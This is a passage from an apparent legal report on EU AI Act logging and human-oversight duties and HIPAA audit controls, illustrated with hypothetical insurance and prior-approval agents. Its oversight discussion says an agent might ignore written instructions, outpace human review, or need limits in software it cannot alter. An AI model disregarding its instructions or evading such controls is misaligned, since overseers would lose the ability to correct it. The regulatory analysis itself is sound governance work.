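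A vendor that misreads Article 18 and keeps every applicant's log for ten years may breach the GDPR, because it has no good reason to hold most of that health data. Deleting old technical documentation along with the logs breaches the AI Act, and may leave the vendor unable to tell an authority what a recorded score meant.

The six-month minimum is often too short for Agent B's logs. A customer with a one-year policy may not question the price until renewal, when a log kept for only six months would be gone. Article 26(6) also requires the insurer, as a financial institution, to keep the logs as part of its records under financial services law. As with the refused loans in the previous section, it makes sense to keep a small file on each price for longer than the detailed technical log.

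### When the rules apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Agent B and other systems with listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 18, 19, 21, 26 or 73.

For AI systems in regulated products, the Commission must identify by 2 August 2027 the cases where product safety law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It may limit the Act's requirements in those cases, including those on logging.

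The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But they bind providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet. A vendor can therefore reasonably plan to comply with both articles from December 2027, although the amendment does not address this mismatch.

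Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the start date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. If the vendor launches Agent B in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it can keep selling the agent without meeting Article 12. Agents tend to change often, so few vendors are likely to benefit for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

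### What the draft standards would add

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these voluntary standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a standard referenced there has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

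The 2026 European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, covers only logging. An older project entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, describes a first part that also covered transparency and human oversight. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which is the subject of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from the German standards body (DIN).

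CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the logging draft, starts from the same purposes as Article 12. It defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. If Agent B normally refers unusual cases to an employee and one day refers none, that would count as an event. Other examples are changes in accuracy, security status and data quality.

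The provider would have to use the hazardous situations it has identified to decide how much traceability its system needs. If a possible harm is irreversible, for example, the provider would have to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems, that could be much longer than six months. The draft also covers protecting logs, privacy and continually reassessing which events to record.

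One of the standard's notes describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning for an authority or provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention the affected person, so a vendor that followed the standard might still lack the records an insurer needs to explain a price under the GDPR.

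Most of the technical detail is in a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European draft references. The version in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a typical log entry as having a time, a source identifier, an event code, the recorded data and a measure of severity. It groups the triggers for logging into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. An outlier in the input, a sign of bias or a gradual decline in a model's performance could each trigger an entry. Providers would choose which events to log based on risk and would have to justify their criteria in the technical documentation. A later section covers more recent proposals for agents, which go further.

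Neither standard can yet give a provider the presumption of conformity. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for public comment (the enquiry stage). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the international text as a final draft. According to its catalogue entries, CEN-CENELEC expects to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 and the European adoption of the international one on 14 June 2027.

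Work on the standards is well behind schedule. They were originally due in April 2025, but the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline published by the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next edition. Using this shortcut for logging would save time, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

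A related standard, EN 18286, took about three months to go from adoption to applicability. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It covers a provider's quality management, so it does not determine what a log must contain. If the logging standard came out at the end of May 2027 and took as long to become applicable, providers would have about three months to adapt before the rules start in December.

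The Commission must also issue guidelines. Those on classification were due by 2 February 2026, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, still described them as a draft in the spring. The Act sets no deadline for the guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 12. The July amendment extended their scope to Article 26, so they should also help deployers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for post-market monitoring plans.

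### Whether the vagueness is useful

There is a good case for keeping Article 12's logging requirements general. They apply to AI insurance agents, programs that rank job applicants and safety software in lifts. A single list of events for all of these would either be very short or include many entries irrelevant to most systems. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 24970, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and the relevant events can change as its users and environment change. Logging also costs money and can slow a system down, and every unnecessary field in logs that contain health data adds a privacy risk.

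EU lawmakers used similar reasoning in the July amendment, which removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for post-market monitoring plans. This was partly to give providers more flexibility to adapt the plans to their own organisations. A voluntary template is meant to guide providers who want it.

Companies can reply that they have to build their systems before anyone tells them how much logging is enough. A small vendor risks a fine under the AI Act if it logs too little and under the GDPR if it logs everything to be safe. The amendment's preamble largely supports this complaint. It says that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also gives the late standards and guidance as a reason for postponing the rules, and warns of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states.

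Even with finished standards, providers that choose which events to log based on the risks they have identified will have the weakest logs for the risks they missed. A vendor that never considered sex discrimination might not record the data needed to detect it. Continual reassessment would help only after someone noticed the problem, and it could not recover data that was never recorded.

The flexibility argument is convincing for events specific to one kind of system, but much weaker for basic facts that are useful for almost every system that decides about people, such as the time, the software version, a reference to the input, the output and any human intervention. The EU has written such lists before, for police databases in the Law Enforcement Directive and for biometric identification in Article 12. A similar short list for the other uses in Annex III would have given vendors a clear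 minimum while leaving them free to choose the rest. Until the standards are published, a vendor in Agent B's position can reasonably start with those basic facts and record why it added or left out anything else.

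## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to appoint people who are able to do this. For Agent B, which prices health insurance, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the insurer. Both duties start on 2 December 2027.

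### How the vendor and the insurer share the work

The European Commission's *Article 14* distinguishes measures the provider builds into the system from measures it identifies for the deployer to carry out. The vendor might build in a limit that stops Agent B from raising a renewal price by more than 20%. It might also specify that an underwriter at the insurer should look at 100 prices a week. The Act allows either approach or both, as long as the measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The vendor must identify the insurer's measures before sale and describe them in the instructions for use, so it cannot just tell the insurer to arrange some oversight.

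The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the insurer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An experienced underwriter can judge a premium but may never have learned how Agent B works, and a junior employee who has taken the vendor's course may have no authority to change a price. Overseers also need enough time, and a technician to call when the system behaves oddly. The Act lets the insurer organise its staff as it likes and sets no minimum number of overseers or maximum caseload.

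The July 2026 amendment softened a related duty in Article 4, which had required all providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy among their staff. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. An insurer that offers its underwriters an optional online course may therefore have met Article 4, but Article 26(2) did not change, so the insurer must still make sure that the people overseeing Agent B have the training they need.

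Companies tend to underestimate the evidence they need to demonstrate human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. As in the Uber case, training records and written authority to overrule the system would be better evidence. The insurer could add a dated appointment and caseload figures for each overseer.

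### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The only specific feature it mentions is a stop button, and it does not specify how to prove that oversight features work. The features and records suggested here for Agent B are one way to comply.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The vendor could explain briefly where Agent B's prices are unreliable, such as for applicants over 80, because the test data included few of them. A dashboard could alert overseers if the average price for any group moved by more than 5% in a week. The test results would support the vendor's explanation, and the insurer could record who opened each alert and what they did about it.

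They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Most people would soon stop reading a warning on the login screen. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is not binding, but it lists a "forced error" among its measures. Agent B could do this by occasionally showing an underwriter a deliberately wrong price, without sending it to a customer, and then telling them whether they had caught it. The insurer would record the date and result of each test, and any extra training that followed.

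The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A price of €310 a month means little by itself, so Agent B could show the base price, each surcharge and the medical fact behind it, with a link to the document that fact came from. An underwriter could then notice that the agent had read "family history of diabetes" as diabetes. In a more dangerous example from AESIA, a faulty device misreads a patient's blood and the system proposes the wrong dose of insulin. A doctor who sees only the dose is unlikely to spot the error. The insurer should keep a copy of the information on the screen to prove what the underwriter could see.

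Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Agent B therefore needs a field for entering a different price, a way to price an applicant without the agent, and a way to correct a price the customer has already received. The log should show the original price, the new one, who changed it and why. If nobody overrides a price for a year, the insurer can still test the override function to show that it works.

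Finally, someone must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state". If an underwriter stops Agent B halfway through 3,000 renewals, the insurer needs to know which customers have already received a new price, and the others should keep their old price until an employee takes over. A drill every six months would test this. The record of each drill should include when the command was given, when the agent stopped and which cases were unfinished.

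### Two people for a biometric match

Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it. According to the recital explaining this rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, the two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The rule should not cause unnecessary delay, and it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

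Such a log would be weak evidence that the checks were separate, because two entries three seconds apart may mean that the second officer looked at the first officer's answer instead of the face. The evidence would be stronger if the system hid the first answer until the second officer had given their own.

The exception to the two-person requirement covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where that requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force cannot decide this for itself, and the exception does not cover stadium operators. The exception is worrying because a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Other provisions of the Act still prohibit police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a system's output.

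### Oversight without approving every price

For all other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on how large a penalty courts can enforce when human oversight has to remain effective, interprets it as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. Agent B could send out 5,000 prices a week while two underwriters watched the alerts and checked a sample. Compliance with Article 14 depends on whether people could effectively supervise and correct the system, whereas the application of Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person had a meaningful part in the individual decision.

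*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that good supervision may protect people better than an approval step. An employee who has to approve every output is a necessary part of the process but may do little more than rubber-stamp the outputs. An overseer, in the paper's sense, is outside the normal chain of decisions and can intervene without handling every case. The paper contrasts this with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording seems at first to require only a person in the chain, though the Amsterdam court in the Uber case required more than symbolic involvement. Still, the paper is right that having a person in the process does not guarantee oversight.

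An insurer can therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach the GDPR. If the vendor has supplied all five abilities and the insurer has appointed two well-trained underwriters, Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act are satisfied. But most prices go out before anyone has looked at them, so they are solely automated decisions under the GDPR. If Agent B uses diagnoses and the insurer has neither the applicants' explicit consent nor a law that permits this, the insurer breaches Article 22 of the GDPR.

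Another insurer might have an underwriter spend twenty minutes on every application and treat Agent B's price as one factor among several. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because a person really makes the decision. But the vendor breaches Article 14 of the AI Act if it provides no way to stop the agent and no information about its weaknesses. The insurer also breaches Article 26(2) of the AI Act if the underwriter has no training on the system. An employee who clicks "approve" on 400 prices a day and has no power to change them would not help the insurer comply with either law.

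Complying with the AI Act is not a defence under the GDPR, or vice versa. In AGORA's copy of the original Act, Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected, with narrow exceptions that do not concern automated decisions. The same underwriters can supervise Agent B and reconsider individual prices when customers complain, but the insurer needs to keep records of both the supervision and the reconsidered prices.

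### What the insurer must assess and tell customers

Before it first uses Agent B, the insurer must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. The assessment must describe how often and for how long the insurer will use the system, whom it will affect, what specific risks it poses, and how the insurer will respond if something goes wrong. It must also describe how the insurer will carry out the oversight measures in the vendor's instructions.

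An authority can compare that description with what happened. If the insurer wrote in the assessment that underwriters would check 100 prices a week, and the log contains only 12 checks, it will find it hard to argue that it had always planned on 12. The insurer has to update the assessment when circumstances change, so it can reduce the number, but only in writing. However, the insurer writes the assessment itself, and a careless insurer may copy the vendor's instructions.

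Article 26(11) requires the insurer to inform applicants that it is using Agent B on them. The duty covers listed high-risk systems that make, or help make, decisions about people, so it applies even if an underwriter sets the final price. According to the Act's preamble, the notice should give the system's purpose and the type of decisions involved, and mention the right to an explanation. The insurer should keep each version of the notice and a record of which applicants received it.

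Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can restrict this right.

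Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. If Agent B sets a price alone, the customer can rely on the GDPR for an explanation, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 86 matters more if an underwriter makes the final decision based on the agent's output, because the GDPR's rules on explaining automated decisions may not apply. The insurer would then have to explain what Agent B recommended and what the underwriter did with the recommendation, so a log containing only the final price would not be enough.

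In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the GDPR's definition of the right to an explanation also applies to the AI Act. BEUC asks the EU for guidelines to ensure that consumers can act on the explanations they receive, and that a poor explanation leads to enforcement and redress.

### When Article 86 applies

Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX and the amendment on EUR-Lex postponed only parts of Chapter III. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date remains August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date for that article.

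A customer would struggle to use the Article 86 right to an explanation today. Like Articles 72 and 73, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the uses listed in Annex III high-risk, does not apply yet. The customer could argue that Annex III already lists these uses, so a court can tell which systems Article 86 covers.

That reply is hard to defend because Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market. The exemption protects operators, who include deployers, and every system that an insurer uses today is already on the market or in service. The better reading is therefore that customers cannot enforce Article 86 before 2 December 2027. Even after that date, they could not enforce it against an insurer that still uses an old version of Agent B whose design has not changed significantly.

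The amendment does not state this expressly, so an insurer that refuses a request in the meantime takes some risk. The insurer could instead answer the request, since it needs much the same records for the GDPR.

### Legal criticisms of Article 14

Some scholars doubt that people can oversee systems they do not understand. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 assumes people can oversee AI effectively, although they have performed poorly at it in studies (covered in a later section). The paper adds that without training and a sufficiently transparent system, overseers have nothing substantial to review. An underwriter, for example, cannot trace how a large language model arrived at a surcharge, and even the model's developers can do so only partly.

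However, Article 14 does not require that kind of understanding. A doctor can use a blood test without knowing the chemistry, provided they know how often it is wrong and for which patients. If a system is so opaque that nobody can oversee it effectively, the provider may not sell it for a high-risk use. This is a good answer for systems with measurable errors, but it is less convincing for Agent B, because nobody knows for certain what the right price for an individual applicant would have been.

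The same uncertainty makes the rule on automation bias hard to enforce, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). To prove that bias affected a decision, an authority would need to know what the decision would have been without it, which is often difficult or impossible. An underwriter who accepted a price of €310 may have deferred to the agent or simply agreed with it. The paper suggests that technical standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Planting errors would also help, because the insurer knows the right answer in those cases, although staff may be more alert if they expect a test.

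Oversight can also shift blame to the overseer. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites the work of the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. If Agent B overcharges a customer, the log will show which underwriter missed the error, but perhaps not that the screen layout made it easy to miss. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* adds that the causes of automation bias do not match the Act's division of responsibilities. For example, the vendor must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the insurer decides how many prices they have to check in an hour.

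Articles 14 and 26 place duties on companies, not on individual overseers. If an underwriter had no time to look at the prices, the insurer failed to provide the support that Article 26(2) requires and may face a fine. Caseload figures could then protect the underwriter, but they would not stop a manager from taking disciplinary action, which is a matter for employment law.

Fines do not compensate anyone, and the EU has withdrawn its proposed rules on AI liability. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points to the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026. It makes claims easier to prove through disclosure duties and rebuttable presumptions that a product was defective and caused the harm. That could help a patient injured by a faulty insulin pump, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses such as an excessive premium.

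AI agents may also act faster than people can follow. Article 14 fits best when a person considers a system's output after it is produced. Agent B might read a medical letter, query two databases, set a price and email the customer within ten seconds. By the time an underwriter opens the case, the customer may have turned down the policy and gone without cover. The July amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but the list adds no rules for overseeing agents.

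Under the recital on human oversight, a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override. People would then set limits for Agent B in advance instead of following each step. For example, the agent might be unable to charge more than €600 a month, or to email a price until an hour had passed. These limits should be in separate software that the agent has no permission to change, because a model might not follow a written instruction. Article 14 supports this approach by requiring measures that match the system's autonomy. AESIA similarly advises that the less people can oversee a system, the more verification and governance it needs.

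Such limits work only for problems someone has foreseen. If Agent B charged women slightly more than men, every price might still stay within the limits.

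## What HIPAA requires on recording and reviewing access to health data

Agent A handles a US health plan's requests for prior approval of treatment. It comes under HIPAA's Security Rule because it reads patients' electronic records. The rule requires the plan and the vendor to log activity in systems that hold electronic protected health information (ePHI) and to review the logs regularly. HIPAA does not require a person to review the agent's decisions, though some other US laws do.

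### What the Security Rule requires

The rule is in Part 164 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, in the government's continuously updated online eCFR, contains mandatory standards and more detailed specifications. Each specification is either "required" or "addressable". An organisation must adopt an addressable specification if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise it must document why not, and use an equivalent measure if that is reasonable. For example, a hospital might decide not to log surgeons off automatically from screens in an operating theatre, and to control who enters the room instead.

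Five provisions matter most for audit trails. The examples for Agent A do not come from the rule.

| Provision | What it requires | Example for Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| Audit controls, 164.312(b) | Mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing or using ePHI | An entry each time the agent opens a patient's file, and a tool for searching the entries |
| Activity review, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) | Procedures for regularly reviewing records such as audit logs and access reports | A weekly check for files the agent opened without a matching request |
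| Unique user identification, 164.312(a)(2)(i) | A unique name or number for identifying and tracking users | Separate logins for every nurse and doctor who works with the agent |
| Integrity, 164.312(c) | Protection of ePHI from improper alteration or destruction | A check that the agent has not overwritten a diagnosis |
| Authentication, 164.312(d) | Procedures to verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed | A credential that only this agent can use |

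Like Article 12 of the AI Act, the audit controls standard does not list which events to record. Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations* reproduces the commentary HHS published with the final rule. In it, HHS adopted its proposal that organisations record and examine system activity, and left them to decide how intensively to do so through their own risk analysis. A two-doctor practice can therefore log less than a national insurer. But an organisation that recorded only logins, and not which files each user opened, would struggle to examine anything useful.

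The rule doesn't define "regularly" either, and nobody has to read every line. If Agent A handles 2,000 requests a day and each produces 40 entries, a privacy officer would have 80,000 entries a day to read, which is too many. Software can compare the files opened with the requests received and send the officer the 15 that don't match a request. The plan should also record what the officer did about those 15, or it will have little evidence that the review took place.

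The integrity standard protects ePHI and does not mention logs. A log entry showing that Agent A opened a named patient's cancer file is itself ePHI, so the standard covers it. The standard does not strictly cover an entry showing only that someone changed the agent's settings, though an intruder might want to delete that entry. Storing logs where the system's administrators cannot edit them protects both kinds of entry.

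Good logs can also reduce the number of people an organisation must notify after a breach. HIPAA presumes that improper access to unsecured health data is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data were compromised, and one factor is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data. Suppose a thief uses Agent A's credential for two days. If the logs are complete, the plan may be able to show that the thief opened only 340 members' files and notify those 340 people, when it might otherwise have to notify every member.

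However, an access log is of limited use for understanding a denial. It can show that Agent A opened a 60-page file at 10:14, but it does not have to show which pages the agent relied on, which version of the model ran, or why the agent recommended the denial.

### Memorial Healthcare System: logs that nobody reviewed

HHS announced in *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017) that Memorial Healthcare System, a nonprofit that runs six hospitals in South Florida, had paid $5.5 million to settle potential HIPAA violations. Memorial had reported in April 2012 that employees had looked at patients' data without permission, and it added to that report three months later, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *OCR Settlement Emphasizes Importance of Audit Controls*.

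The worst failure involved the login of a former employee at an affiliated doctor's practice, which gave access to patient data for a year before anyone noticed. IAPP reports that 80,000 people were affected through that login, while Healthcare Dive gives the total of 115,143. The law firm Foley Hoag, in *Want to Know Why Memorial Healthcare Systems Is Paying HHS OCR*, attributes the size of the payment to a long failure to close security holes, which led to identity theft and fraudulent tax returns.

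Memorial had policies on access, and its systems kept records of activity. According to HHS, it failed to review those records regularly, even though it had identified the problem in its own risk analyses several times between 2007 and 2012. A fairly simple monthly check of active logins against a current staff list from each affiliated practice might have worked.

Memorial settled and accepted a three-year corrective action plan, so no court tested HHS's account. Memorial said it would continue to monitor access "vigorously", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Memorial Healthcare Systems Agrees to $5.5 Million HIPAA Settlement*.

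In May 2025, BayCare Health System, also in Florida, agreed to pay HHS $800,000 to settle a similar case. A patient had complained that a stranger contacted her with photographs of her medical records. HHS traced the access to the login of a former employee at a doctor's practice, and again alleged that the health system had not regularly reviewed activity in its systems.

HHS also enforces HIPAA against health plans, including those of employers outside health care. In June 2026, it announced a settlement with the benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after investigating a ransomware attack (HHS, 2026).

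An agent can cause the same problem as a departed employee. If the plan replaces Agent A with another product but does not cancel Agent A's credential, anyone who obtains that credential can still use it to read files. Staff lists would not reveal this, because the agent was never on one.

### Whether an agent is a "user"

The Security Rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". HIPAA's general definition of "person" covers people, companies and other public or private entities, but does not mention software. The access control standard, however, limits access to "those persons or software programs" with access rights. Because HHS named software there but not in the definition of a user, the more natural reading is that Agent A is not a user and that the rule on unique user identification does not strictly cover it.

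One can reasonably argue for the opposite reading. "Entity" ought to add something to "person", and computer engineers commonly use the word for a program or device that must prove its identity. HHS also wrote these provisions in 2003, when few people imagined software that could choose on its own which medical records to open.

The plan doesn't need to settle this question. Agent A is a software program, so it needs its own access rights under the access control standard. The audit controls standard covers activity in the system, whatever caused it, and the plan can hardly examine that activity if it can't tell the agent's actions from those of the plan's staff.

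Suppose the vendor saves time by running Agent A under a nurse's login. The log then shows that the nurse opened 900 files between midnight and 6 a.m. A privacy officer cannot tell whether the agent was doing its job or someone was copying records. If one of the files is her former husband's, the nurse can say that the agent opened it, and the plan may be unable to prove otherwise. She could also be blamed for something the agent did.

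The agent also gets all of the nurse's permissions, including any it doesn't need. When she leaves, the plan must either close her login, which stops the agent, or keep it open, which repeats Memorial's mistake.

A shared software account avoids blaming the nurse, but if Agent A and a second agent that drafts appeal letters both appear in the log as "svc_ai", the plan can't tell which one opened a file. It also can't cut off one without stopping the other. The plan should give each agent its own identifier and record the request the agent was working on and any employee who started the task. A later section covers the wider case for agent identities.

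### Do logs have to be kept for six years?

HIPAA does not clearly require companies to keep audit logs for six years, though many believe it does. *45 C.F.R. § 164.316* requires organisations to keep their written security policies and procedures, and a record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires them to document. They must keep this documentation for six years from the date it was created or was last in effect, whichever is later.

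The argument for including logs relies on the word "activity". The audit controls standard requires organisations to log activity in their information systems. On this view, a log is a written record of an activity that the rule requires, so an organisation that deletes it after a year has destroyed required documentation.

The other side points out that the audit controls standard requires organisations to "record and examine" activity and never uses the word "document". HHS used that word where it wanted documentation, as in the duty to document security incidents and their outcomes. On this reading, the six-year retention requirement would cover the plan's logging policy and its report on a stolen credential, but not the millions of raw log entries used to write the report.

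The second reading fits the text better, but relying on it is risky. HHS can seek civil penalties for six years after a violation, and an organisation that deleted its logs early may have no records to defend itself with. Petronella Technology Group's *HIPAA Security Rule* claims that most organisations keep the logs themselves for six years. Petronella sells security services and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence.

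The cost depends on what the log contains. At 80,000 entries a day, Agent A would produce about 175 million entries in six years. At a kilobyte each, they would need about 175 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. A full trace of the agent's work would be many times larger and, as with Agent B, riskier to hold. The plan could keep the short access entries for six years and delete full traces much sooner, unless they concern a security incident or a disputed denial.

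### Limits on what the agent and its vendor may see

HIPAA's Privacy Rule generally requires organisations to use and disclose only the minimum health data necessary for the purpose. This limit doesn't apply when a doctor requests records to treat a patient, but it applies to Agent A because HIPAA treats prior approval as a payment activity. To decide whether to pay for a knee scan, the agent may need the patient's X-rays and notes on earlier physiotherapy, but it probably doesn't need notes on depression.

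The Privacy Rule bars organisations from using an entire medical record unless they can specifically justify needing all of it, so the plan should use permissions to limit which documents the language model can open. An instruction to ignore the psychiatric notes would not be enough, because the model would still receive them. If the log records the type of each document opened, the plan can check whether the model ever opened psychiatric files while handling knee requests.

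The Security Rule binds the vendor directly, but the plan still needs a written contract before letting the vendor handle ePHI. The contract must require the vendor to comply with the rule and to report any security incident it becomes aware of, including breaches. The vendor must also obtain the same commitments from subcontractors that handle the data. A company that hosts the model and receives patients' records from the vendor is normally a subcontractor, so the vendor needs a contract with it before sending any records.

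HIPAA does not expressly require the contract to give the plan access to the vendor's security logs. A plan that wants to find out why Agent A opened a file should negotiate that access before it signs. It may soon have a chance to do so, because HHS amended the Privacy Rule in November 2026 and many organisations will have to revise their contracts. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports an extended transition period for qualifying agreements with business associates.

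### What patients can find out

HIPAA gives patients a right to an accounting, which is a list of certain disclosures of their data. The list covers the six years before the request, according to GPO's *§ 164.528 Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020), a government edition of the rule. For each disclosure, the plan must normally state the date, the recipient, the data disclosed and the reason.

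The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, so it is much less informative than it sounds. HHS's *Right to an Accounting of Disclosures* confirms that the Privacy Rule does not require organisations to document information they use or disclose for those purposes. Nearly everything Agent A does is for payment, so a patient won't see on the list that it sent their scan to an outside medical reviewer. The plan does have to include the disclosure if Agent A emails the scan to the wrong company by mistake.

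The accounting also covers only disclosures outside the organisation, so a patient could not use it to find out which employees, or which agent, had opened the file. The Security Rule still requires the plan to record that activity but gives the patient no right to see the log. Congress tried in 2009 to widen the accounting to cover payment and treatment disclosures made through electronic health records. In 2011 HHS proposed going further and giving patients a report of everyone who had accessed their electronic records. Hospitals and insurers objected to the cost, and HHS did not finalise the proposal.

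A patient who wants to challenge a refusal will get more from the separate right of access to their records, which include a plan's claims and case management files. Under the November 2026 amendment, organisations will have to answer access requests within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible extension of up to 30 days. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the new rule, gives the rule's effective date as 19 January 2027. According to Pennic, organisations then have 180 days to comply, so the shorter deadline will apply from July 2027. HIPAA has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to an explanation of how the software used the records.

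### The stalled revision of the Security Rule

HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule on 6 January 2025 but has not finalized it. In November 2025, the law firm Alston & Bird described the revision as on track, with final action scheduled for May 2026 (*HIPAA Security Rule*, 2025). HHS has since moved that date to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026).

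Lawyers interpret the delay differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least part of the revision. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) stresses that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule still applies. The technical safeguards in force in July 2026, set out in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, had not changed since 2013. Even if HHS keeps to the July 2027 date, its proposed timetable would give organisations until early 2028 to comply.

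The revision would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable specifications. It would also require a written inventory of technology assets and a map of how ePHI moves through the network, both updated at least once a year. HHS said it would expect the inventory to include AI software that handles ePHI. The plan would therefore have to list Agent A, and its risk analysis should consider which data the agent can reach and who receives its output.

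The proposal is considerably more specific about logging than the current text. Organisations would have to monitor activity in relevant systems in real time and alert staff to signs of unauthorised access. "Activity" would include creating, accessing, sending, changing, copying and deleting ePHI. But organisations would still choose an appropriate retention period for their logs, so the dispute over whether logs must be kept for six years could continue.

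The proposal would require a unique identifier for each user and each technology asset, and its definition of a technology asset includes software. This would largely settle whether an agent needs its own identifier, since the vendor could no longer argue that Agent A falls outside the rule because it isn't a user. It is less clear whether two agents on the same model would count as one piece of software or two.

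HHS estimated that the revision would cost about $9 billion in the first year, and the health industry has objected strongly. Some objections are about vagueness. EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from a trade group for makers of health record software, criticises rules that would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Naming a standard would make compliance easier to check, but the rule could then become outdated. The current rule is general enough to have largely avoided that risk, but it leaves each plan to work out what logging an AI agent requires.

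### Where US law requires a person to review a denial

The clearest federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people covered by the federal Medicare programme. If such a plan expects to refuse all or part of a treatment as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the case before the plan decides. Since 2024, the reviewer has needed expertise in the field of medicine relevant to the treatment. Agent A could approve requests for such a plan on its own, but could not refuse one on medical grounds without that review.

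The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency responsible for the programme, explained in February 2024 that this allows a plan to use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but not to stop paying on the basis of that prediction alone. The plan must consider the individual patient's condition.

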